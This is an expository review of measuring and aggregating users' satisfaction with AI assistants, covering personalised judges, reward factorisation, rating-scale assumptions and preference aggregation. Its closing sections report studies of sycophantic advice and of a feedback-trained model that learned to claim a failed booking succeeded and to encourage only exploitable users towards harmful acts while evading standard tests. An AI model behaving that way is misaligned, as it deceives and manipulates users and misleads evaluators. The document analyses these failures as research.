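Two further results raise doubts about the estimator. Qwen3-8B, the small model inside it, scored 4.47 when it wrote the replies itself, slightly above minimax-m2.7. Qwen3-8B may be good at planning tasks, or the estimator may overrate replies like those its own model writes. Wang and colleagues also gave three models excerpts from the user's past conversations, which should have helped them personalise their replies, but predicted satisfaction fell slightly for all three. They conclude that adding raw excerpts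 isn't enough, but an estimator that can't detect good personalisation would produce the same result.

The ranking is a reasonable basis for examining minimax-m2.7 more closely before deploying it for such tasks. The top three assistants' scores differ by 0.02, which is too little to choose between them. Wang and colleagues call the benchmark a screening step before user studies. Some of the original users could rate replies from two or three of the assistants to show whether the predicted gaps are real.

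### Past choices as examples

Another way to personalise a judge is to put some of the person's past judgements in its prompt. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also answer "neutral". Unlike Wang and colleagues, they included the two comparisons that show whether a judge has learned about the individual.

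One test replaced the annotator's examples with other people's. The judges' accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. Both differences are statistically significant, so the annotator's own examples did give the judges some information about that person.

The other comparison was a rule that always predicts the annotator's most frequent answer. The judges did 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference is significant. The prompt's design may partly explain why the judges didn't significantly beat the rule. It shows equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples where possible, even if the annotator almost always chooses neutral, so the judge can't learn how common each answer is. For the ten annotators who did both tasks, the rate of neutral answers on one task correlated at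 0.73 with the rate on the other. A judge that also received the annotator's rate of neutral answers might beat the simple rule.

He and colleagues also examined the cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The judges predicted the annotator's answer in 37% of these cases on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so the judges captured very little of what made these people unusual. He and colleagues say that no prediction based on the group could achieve this accuracy, which is true of a rule that always follows the majority, since it would get all of these cases wrong.

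Using eight examples instead of one raised average accuracy from 44.4% to 50.3% on harmlessness and from 49.1% to 51.9% on helpfulness. After finishing, the annotators watched recordings of their sessions and explained their choices aloud. Adding these explanations to the examples raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding logs of clicks and reading times lowered accuracy. The best setup that He and colleagues recommend, with eight explained examples, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. They chose it from 64 setups by its results on the same test items, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

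### Judging from a description

Many users have never rated anything, but a developer may know their age, occupation or country. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models a description of a person using details like these, called a persona, and asked which of two answers that person had preferred. The best model, GPT-4, averaged 72.5% accuracy across four datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

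That average includes a set of Reddit posts in which one answer openly reflects a trait in the persona. GPT-4 was right on 94.6% of those, but averaged about 65% on the other three datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to persona sparsity, meaning that the description often has no bearing on the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about what they like to drink.

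Even GPT-4's 73% accuracy on PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot conversations, is weak evidence of personalisation. When the researchers removed everything from the persona except religion, accuracy was still 73%, calculated from the published counts. GPT-4 was apparently choosing the reply that most people would prefer. Dong and colleagues point out that many of the pairs of replies differ greatly in quality. On survey questions about people's opinions, the full persona did improve accuracy, but only from 59% to 63%.

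People given the same information did about as well. On 300 of the survey questions, GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, and the majority vote of three crowd workers was right 63.3% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they can't infer a preference that the description doesn't reveal.

Dong and colleagues also had the models rate their certainty. On the survey questions, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when it gave a certainty of at least 80 out of 100, but only 16% of its answers met that threshold. A developer could use the persona in those cases and the shared estimate in the rest. The approach is less convincing on PRISM, where GPT-4 was right on 88% of its confident answers even when it was given only the person's religion.

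*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) instead has a language model write the persona from the user's own interactions. Such a persona is more likely to contain relevant preferences, but new users don't have the history needed to write one.

### Shared preference patterns

Reward models score an assistant's replies so that developers can train it to write better ones. They, too, usually learn a single score per reply for all users, based on people's choices between replies. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, such a model scores both replies about the same and satisfies neither user.

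Training a separate model for each person would avoid this but would need far too many choices from everyone. Reward factorisation is a compromise. It learns a few scoring patterns from all users together, then describes each user by how much weight to give each pattern:

score for user u = w₁ · pattern₁(reply) + w₂ · pattern₂(reply) + …

Suppose one pattern gives a detailed travel plan 2 points and a short one 0, and another pattern does the reverse. If Ana's weights on the two patterns are 0.8 and 0.2, the detailed plan scores 1.6 for her and the short one 0.4. If Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the detailed plan scores 0.6 for him and the short one 1.4. The usual logistic formula for choices gives Ben a 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 69% chance of choosing the short plan.

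For a new user, *LoRe* (2025) keeps the patterns fixed and learns only the weights. Two numbers then describe Ben's preferences, and estimating them takes far fewer choices than estimating a whole model. The weights also allow a user to fall between patterns, which the two groups that Fu and colleagues used did not.

The method can represent a new mixture of known tastes, but not a taste that none of the patterns reflects. If no one in the training data cared whether a travel plan was wheelchair accessible, no set of weights will make the estimates account for it. The patterns come only from choices, so predicting Ben's satisfaction also requires some ratings, as with PairSAT.

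### How many ratings a new user must give

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a few answers from a user are enough to improve on a shared model. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), fewer than ten answers from a new user raised AUC by 10–15% over a shared reward model. AUC measures how well a model separates preferred replies from rejected ones. A separate model for each user performed poorly. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), a similar model needed a few dozen ranked pairs to adapt to a new user.

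| Source | What the person provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1 to 8 past choices as examples | Accuracy levels off after 4 |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | Fewer than 10 choices | Better than a shared reward model |
| *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* | A few dozen ranked pairs | Enough to adapt the model |
| *LLM-Rubric* | About 6 to 30 rated conversations | Reasonable with 6, levels off at around 25 |

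These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the studies predicted different things and counted different kinds of answers. For the last row, the researchers reduced the data for all judges at once, so the shared weights were also trained on less data.

Learning what dissatisfies someone takes longer. If 16% of a user's ratings are 3 or lower, ten ratings will include fewer than two of these on average, and about one user in six will have none. An estimator can't learn what separates Clara's 3s from her 4s if she has never given a 3. Wang and colleagues had roughly 54 past ratings per user, far more than most products collect.

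Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) treats this as an experimental design problem, where the aim is to estimate the user's weights from as few choices as possible. Asking Ben to choose between a detailed plan and a short one helps show whether he likes detail, which he couldn't reveal by choosing between two equally detailed plans.

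It may also be possible to fit an estimator to a person without any labelled preferences. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranks candidate texts using only a profile of the user's content. On three datasets, its method matched VPL, the strongest factorisation method in the comparison, which used the user's labelled choices. The test measured how many words the selected text shared with a reference text, so it doesn't show that users would have been equally satisfied.

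Until a user has given some answers, the safest prediction is the one shared across users. The network in *LLM-Rubric* can make this prediction for a new judge by starting that judge's personal weights at zero.

### The cost in privacy

All of these methods require the developer to keep data about how each person judges things. An offset is a single number and a set of pattern weights is a short list, but a written memory can contain much more. Wang and colleagues used profiles that included age, occupation, personality and spending habits, and the memory adds what the person asked for in earlier conversations. The researchers removed names and payment details and scanned the text for phone numbers and similar identifiers, but they warn that personal information may remain in the conversations.

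*LLM-Rubric* suggests differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the finished network reveals little about any individual. This suits the shared weights but is harder to apply to a judge's personal weights, which are meant to record that judge's preferences, so a developer would have to restrict access to them instead. The paper also warns that a model of what appeals to someone can be used to keep that person engaged even when this harms them, for example by confirming their biases.

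Dong and colleagues argue that personalisation should be opt-in, with explicit consent and no disadvantage for people who decline. That limits what the estimator can learn, because people who agree to share their ratings may differ from those who don't. Developers still have to rely on the shared estimate for anyone who declines.

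## What an average satisfaction score can hide

Even an estimator that predicted everyone's ratings perfectly would not settle which of two assistants is better. Developers usually average the ratings, whether measured or predicted, and prefer the assistant with the higher mean. This relies on four premises:

1. The steps of the scale are equal, so moving a reply from 2 to 3 is worth as much as moving it from 4 to 5.
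2. A 4 means the same from everyone.
3. The people who rated one assistant are comparable to those who rated the other.
4. A gain for some users makes up for an equally large loss to others.

Some comparisons don't need all four premises. If the same people rated both assistants and all of them preferred A, then A is better for them however large the steps between ratings are, and there are no losses to weigh against the gains. The premises matter when some people rate A higher than B and others rate it lower.

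### Equal steps

Suppose one assistant receives only 3s, while another receives as many 2s as 4s. Both average 3. But the numbers only put users' answers in order, and any other numbers in the same order would do that just as well.

| Numbers for the five answers | Mean of the assistant with only 3s | Mean of the assistant with 2s and 4s |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
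| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.5 |

The second row suits people who find a good reply much better than a neutral one. The third suits people who find a bad reply much worse than a neutral one. A general formula shows when renumbering can change the order:

mean of A − mean of B = Σ gapₖ · (share of A's ratings above k − share of B's ratings above k)

Here gapₖ is the distance between answers k and k + 1. The assistant with only 3s has a share of ratings above 2 that is 50 percentage points higher than the other assistant's, and a share above 3 that is 50 points lower, so the ranking depends on whether the gap from 2 to 3 is larger than the gap from 3 to 4. If one assistant has a larger share of ratings above every cut-off, it has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the answers in order.

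Economists have argued about this problem in surveys of happiness. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, go further than renumbering. Two people who both answer "very happy" may not be equally happy, so a group's average also depends on how happiness varies within each answer. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang show that, unless two groups have exactly the same spread, stretching one end of the curve can reverse their ranking. For a stretch at the top, the new mean is

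exp(c · μ + ½ · c² · σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on the original curve and c is the strength of the stretch. Suppose satisfaction has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for assistant A, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for assistant B. B overtakes A once c exceeds 0.91. At that point, satisfaction is still less skewed than incomes in the United States, which Bond and Lang (2018), in the appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, use as a reference point. They reversed nine well-known findings in this way, including results on marriage, children and disability.

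Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that renumbering the answers can reverse a result only if the effect points in different directions at different parts of the scale. For example, as US national income rose between 1973 and 2006, fewer Americans said they were "very happy", but fewer also said "not too happy". If the steps between answers are treated as equal, average happiness fell slightly as income rose. The fall disappears if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is 2.1 times as long as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", but no renumbering turns it into a statistically significant rise. Bond and Lang's stretch does produce such a rise, but Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals of this kind speculative because they depend on differences among people who gave the same answer,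 which the survey never recorded.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measured how unequal the steps are by asking people in the UK and the US to space out the points of an 11-point life-satisfaction scale as they had understood them. The average was 0.17 on an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal.

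The researchers then reran the analyses in 73 published papers on wellbeing. Some renumbering of the answer scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of the 28,522 estimates, but only 25% if the steps were no more unequal than people's answers suggested. Within that limit, almost none of the papers' statistically significant main estimates could be reversed. The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. If satisfaction ratings behave similarly, a clear lead in the mean is more trustworthy than a claim that one update helped twice as much as another.

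Polarised ratings can be an exception. Suppose the second assistant gets 75% 4s and 25% 2s, so it averages 3.5 against 3.0 for the one with only 3s. Its lead reverses if the step from 2 to 3 is more than three times as long as the step from 3 to 4. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, the least uneven scale that reverses the lead has an index of 0.19. That is close to the average they found, but people's steps would have to be uneven in this way.

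Users' behaviour can help check whether the steps between ratings are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite evidence that as people's satisfaction with things such as their jobs and housing rises, their chance of later leaving them falls almost linearly. A developer could test whether the chance that a user returns rises as much between ratings of 2 and 3 as between 4 and 5.

Even if the steps on a rating scale are equal, rounding opinions to whole numbers can reverse a ranking, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) show in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. If a rater always rounds up, an assistant whose replies are all worth 3.1 averages 4, while a better assistant, with half its replies worth 3 and half worth 4, averages 3.5. The effect may be small in practice, since Kaiser and Lepinteur got nearly identical results from whole-number and continuous ratings of life satisfaction.

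### Who rates which assistant

Strict raters lower the average score of whichever assistant they use. Suppose every user would rate assistant A 0.3 points higher than assistant B, and strict users score everything one point lower than lenient ones. If strict users make up 70% of A's users and 30% of B's, A's average will be 0.1 points lower than B's, even though every user would rate A higher.

| | Lenient users' mean | Strict users' mean | Share of strict users | Overall mean |
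|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4.5 | 3.5 | 70% | 3.8 |
| Assistant B | 4.2 | 3.2 | 30% | 3.9 |

B's mean is 0.1 higher, although every user would be more satisfied with A. The extra strict users lower A's mean by 0.4 points (40 percentage points times one point), which is more than its real lead. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. More ratings would make the means more precise but would not correct the reversal.

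If the developer knows which users are strict, giving strict and lenient users equal weight puts A back ahead, 4.0 to 3.7. But when each person rates only one assistant, it is hard to tell a strict rater from one who got bad service. A's users and B's users may also differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of their requests. Assigning users to assistants at random balances all these differences on average.

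The mix of users can also change within one product. Suppose 80% of users give an assistant 4.5 on average and the other 20% give it 2, for an overall mean of 4.0. If the dissatisfied users leave, the mean rises to 4.5 even though the assistant hasn't improved. To notice the problem, the developer would also have to count how many users stop coming back.

### Adding up different people's satisfaction

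Suppose an update raises ratings by 0.2 points for 90% of users and lowers them by 1 point for the other 10%. The mean rises by 0.08 points. To call this an improvement, the developer has to assume that a point represents the same amount of satisfaction for both groups, and that it is acceptable to make a few users much worse off to make many slightly better off.

Whether a point represents the same amount for different people is an old question, called the problem of interpersonal comparison. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes how doubts about such comparisons, including those the economist Lionel Robbins raised in 1932, led economists to define utility by people's preferences and largely stop comparing their feelings. Interest in measuring well-being returned in the 1970s.

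Bond and Lang note that ratings alone, from a survey with three possible answers, can't show whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for saying they are happy. For surveys that offered more answers, Bond and Lang tested whether different groups used the scale in the same way, and rejected this every time. The test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so some rejections may have occurred because that assumption is wrong.

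When the same people rate two assistants, comparing the averages cancels out any constant difference in how harshly they rate, but not differences in how much of the scale they use. Suppose Ana only gives 4s and 5s, while Ben uses the whole scale from 1 to 5. If Ana's score rises from 4 to 5 with an updated assistant and Ben's falls from 5 to 1, their total falls by 3. Ben's change counts four times as much as Ana's, though each moved across their full range. Rescaling their scores to the same range would give them equal weight, but Ana may use a narrow range because the replies matter less to her.

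Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on an earlier proof that averaging across people is justified if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and on the value of each. In machine translation, researchers can approximate this by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation. This is much harder when the task is to plan a weekend in Lisbon, because people disagree about the best plan.

Even if a rating point meant the same thing for every user, measurement couldn't show whether some users' gains justify others' losses. An average also lets many small gains offset a rare but serious failure. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of offensive text, which can make a system unusable for a company even if its other output is good.

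### What choices between replies add up to

Asking people to choose between two replies removes differences in how harshly they rate and how much of the scale they use. But a reward model trained on many people's choices still has to combine them, so this method doesn't entirely avoid comparing people's feelings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences is therefore also a rule for making collective decisions.

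Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule the usual method follows. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but that the model doesn't receive, such as who made it. They prove that, with unlimited choices between randomly drawn pairs of replies, the model ranks replies by their Borda count:

Borda count of a reply = the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies

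The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot. The next table compares this rule with the mean for three travel plans.

| Plan | Rating from 60% of users | Rating from 40% of users | Mean rating | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 60% |
| Short | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 40% |
| Short summary, then details | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 50% |

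A reward model trained on these users' choices would rank the detailed plan first, although 40% of the users rate it 1. The choices show that the majority prefers the detailed plan to the compromise, but not that the majority rates it only half a point higher. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the Borda count does not select a compromise that has the highest total value.

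Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices makes the assistant mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. A model that predicts ratings by regression would keep the information, because it learns the average rating, in which the poorer students' strong preference counts in full.

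The mean does better here only if strength of feeling can be compared between people, and using choices instead of ratings seemed to avoid that assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences can also be dangerous. Ranking replies by average satisfaction and ranking them by people's choices give the same result if disagreement is random noise that affects every reply alike. But the researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from choices alone.

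The Borda count doesn't always follow the majority either. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours as red, green, blue, and three people rank them as blue, red, green. Across each person's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven, blue six and green two, so red comes first. But three of the five people prefer blue to red, and blue would win if green were not an option.

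The ranking can thus depend on which alternatives people saw. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out this weakness. How developers collect labels also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the method does follow majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the result to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits one model to all its visitors' votes, so it effectively ranks assistants by Borda count. Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose more consistently when they care more, so votes do contain some information about strength of feeling.

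Even so, the loss can be large. Suppose each person votes once and picks a perfect reply over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. By the paper's formula, for every method there is some population of users for which it achieves only about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction. This is a worst case, so typical losses may be much smaller. Maximal lotteries, which Khalaf and colleagues used to find a mixture of four models, have the smallest possible worst-case loss. The Borda count's worst-case loss can be about twice as large.

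### Alternatives to the mean

If the same users try both assistants, the developer can count how many prefer each one without worrying about how strictly each user rates or about the mix of users. This takes more of each user's time, and it doesn't show whether either assistant is good enough. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested a version of this with stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Annotators read stories from two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer each source. The results matched the researchers' expectations in all five comparisons, while average ratings on a five-point scale matched them in only two. Those expectations rested partly on the assumption that larger models write better stories.

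Averaging each user's ratings before averaging across users keeps heavy users from dominating the score. Suppose Ana gives 100 ratings that average 4.5, and Ben gives five that average 2. The mean of all the ratings is 4.4, which describes the typical reply. The mean of the two users' averages is 3.25, which describes the typical user but is noisier, because Ben's five ratings count as much as Ana's hundred.

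A high mean satisfaction score can hide failures that show up in the share of dissatisfied turns. Wang and colleagues report both in their benchmark because a small change in the mean can accompany a noticeable change in how often an assistant fails its users. The lowest-ranked assistant, minimax-m2.7, differs from the others especially in its higher share of predicted dissatisfied turns.

Counting dissatisfied turns also involves an assumption about the distances between the five answers. The usual cut-off treats 1 to 3 as dissatisfied and 4 and 5 as satisfied. The share of satisfied turns is therefore the mean after renumbering the answers 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so only the step from 3 to 4 counts. With this cut-off, an assistant that gets only 3s has 100% dissatisfied turns, while one that gets 2s and 4s equally often has 50%. If only 1s and 2s counted as dissatisfied, the figures would be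 0% and 50%.

Renumbering can't change which assistant has the higher median, as Kaiser and Lepinteur point out. But on a five-point scale, the median is often too coarse to be useful. If 55% of one assistant's ratings are 5s and 90% of another's are, both assistants have a median of 5.

If the share of ratings at each score is published, readers can check whether one assistant has a larger share of ratings at or above every cut-off. If neither does, readers can't rank the two from the distribution alone. They also can't tell whether a mixture of 2s and 4s comes from two groups of users or from people who each had some good and some bad replies.

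Developers can do something similar when they have only people's choices between replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the replies explained 89% of the variation in estimated value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that the annotators had used different criteria, even though the model wasn't given each annotator's criterion.

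Results by group show which users gain and which lose. Comparing two assistants within each group also removes any constant difference in how strictly the groups rate. But the developer needs personal data to group users, and the groups quickly become too small for reliable results.

### The case for one number

In a press release about national well-being (Medical Xpress, 2019), Bond calls a single summary score "a really seductive thing" and recommends several measures. But a developer deciding which of two versions to launch must still weigh gains against losses. Choosing the mean in advance makes that weighing explicit and stops the team from looking at six measures afterwards and reporting the one that favours its own version.

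The mean works best for tracking one product with a stable group of users. If the developer asks a new random sample of users for a rating each week, and nearly all of them answer, then the mix of strict and lenient users, their tasks and the way they use the scale should stay about the same. Unequal steps between scale points and differences in strictness still affect the mean, but about equally each week. With 2,000 ratings a week, one per user, and a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error on a weekly change is about 0.06 points. A fall from 4.2 to 4.0 is therefore a reliable sign that something has changed, even if it is hard to say what a 4.2 means. The cause may be a change in the assistant or in users' expectations after an advertising campaign.

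A simple safeguard is to check the shares of ratings above 1, 2, 3 and 4 alongside the mean. If all four shares fell, the mean would have fallen under any numbering that keeps the answers in order. If some rose and others fell, whether satisfaction fell on average depends on how large the differences in satisfaction are between adjacent answers. Even when all four shares move in the same direction, some users may have gained while others lost, so a developer who cares about a particular group still has to look at its ratings separately.

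## Satisfied users and good answers

People rate a reply before they know everything that matters about it. So even if an estimator predicts every person's rating perfectly, and the developer has dealt with the problems of averaging, the estimator shows how satisfied people were when they rated and may still be a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

For example, suppose a friend cancels on a weekend in Lisbon with Ana, and she asks an assistant to help her get his half of the rent for the flat. The assistant calls the friend selfish, says the law requires him to pay, and writes an angry message for her to send.

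| Question | Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Was she satisfied at the time? | Yes, she rates the reply 5 |
| Was the reply correct? | No, the law doesn't oblige him to pay |
| Did she succeed at the task? | Yes, he pays |
| Does she endorse the reply later? | No, the friendship ends and she wishes she hadn't sent the message |

A perfect estimator correctly predicts a 5 here. A good reply can also get a low rating. If the reply had told Ana that her friend owed her nothing, she might have given it a 2 that day and been grateful for it a month later.

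### Where the user is the authority

For some qualities of a reply, such as length, tone and format, there is no better measure than the user's satisfaction. If Ben finds a plan too long, it is too long for him, and an expert who disagrees just has different taste. Outside annotators do badly at judging these qualities. In Chu and colleagues' study, for example, they missed that users had found answers too short.

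Low ratings are also useful evidence about other qualities. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its account of a failed ChatGPT update, OpenAI (2025) notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that everything went right, because users can't mark a reply down for an error they haven't noticed.

Users can judge how long they want a reply to be, but not whether a shorter one leaves out something they need. Ben likes short plans, and he may be delighted with a three-line one until he arrives at a museum that is closed on Mondays. He couldn't have known that the plan lacked something he needed.

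How much a good reply should agree with the person depends on what they want from the assistant. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic in the journal *Science*, points out that people use the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion. Someone who wants only their commas corrected doesn't need their argument challenged, but someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly needs an honest answer, even an unwelcome one.

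### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is in advice about personal conflicts and how people rate it. They first compared replies from 11 models with human answers to 3,027 requests for advice. The human answers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The paper puts the models' rate 48% higher, which appears to mean percentage points, since it also describes the figure as the difference from 39%. Both rates exclude replies without an explicit position, which left only 885 replies for a typical model.

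The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every post they chose, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. According to the earlier preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have cleared the writer half the time. To show that models lean towards the writer, the test would also need posts in which the forum had sided with the writer.

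Some individual replies are clearer evidence. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that there were no bins.

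Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested the effect of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict for which the forum had blamed the writer, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

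| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these effects are statistically significant. A perfect estimator of satisfaction would therefore score the sycophantic replies higher, although they made people less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a reply that disagreed with them, and in 50% after one that took their side.

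The experiment with real conflicts doesn't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. According to the preprint, the comparison model had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. A participant who had behaved well could reasonably rate that model lower. Even so, participants gave it an average quality rating of about 5 out of 7, judging by the published percentages. The experiments with imagined conflicts had a fairer comparison, because the critical reply agreed with the forum's verdict, but their participants had no friendship at stake. None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, which Cheng and colleagues say people often read as approval.

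Asking users more questions about the reply wouldn't reveal the problem. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more, on a scale that covers truthfulness and integrity, and described it as objective about as often as they did the critical model. One reason may be the measured language of such replies. Stanford's report on the research (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model wrote that the behaviour seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship, but never told the user that it was right.

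The experiment that varied tone supports letting users decide on style. Warm, informal replies and machine-like ones did not differ significantly in their effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm in that experiment came from what the reply said about the conflict, so a developer could give people the tone they like without endorsing everything they do.

### Approval and later regret

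The experiments measured people's intentions a few minutes after a reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

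According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up than the rest. The pattern held within each topic, so the choice of topic doesn't explain it.

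Differences between raters might explain the gap in ratings. People who defer to an assistant may approve of most of what it writes. Sharma and colleagues compared conversations from different users and had no ratings of other replies the same person might have received. Comparing each user's rated conversations with and without disempowerment potential would remove constant differences in leniency between users. Users also choose which conversations to rate and are more likely to pick very good or very bad ones.

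The share of thumbs-up was much lower than average in conversations with signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. Some users, for example, had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and came back to write things like "it wasn't me". This looks like the gap between Ana's rating on the day and her opinion a month later, but it is partly a result of how these cases were identified. The classifier often recognised them by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The result also covers only users who returned to the same conversation to complain.

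People who had adopted false beliefs kept giving more thumbs-up than average. Most of them showed no regret, apparently because they still held those beliefs. Asking for a second rating a month later would therefore catch the message Ana regrets, but not the false legal claim if she never learns it was false.

### When the estimate becomes a training target

An estimator that works well as a measure can become a bad one once developers train an assistant to score highly on it. Suppose a rating is the sum of a reply's quality and its flattery, which vary independently and follow bell curves. If a developer selects replies with higher ratings, the expected gain in quality is

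gain in quality = gain in rating · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(flattery))

where Var is the variance across the replies the assistant might give. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and flattery one of 0.5, then 80% of any gain in rating is a gain in quality. Now suppose training has removed most of the bad replies, so that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25. Only 20% of any further gain is then quality, and the rest is flattery. The correlation between ratings and quality falls from 0.89 to 0.45, although the estimator still predicts the ratings perfectly.

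Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, over several rounds to produce replies that earned a thumbs-up and avoid those that earned a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users.

In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

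In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with a description of the user's character. The result held even when the description didn't call these users gullible. The model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour.

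The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are among real users. The model is also very weak by current standards. A stronger one might recognise harmful requests more reliably, but it might also be better at working out what will please each user.

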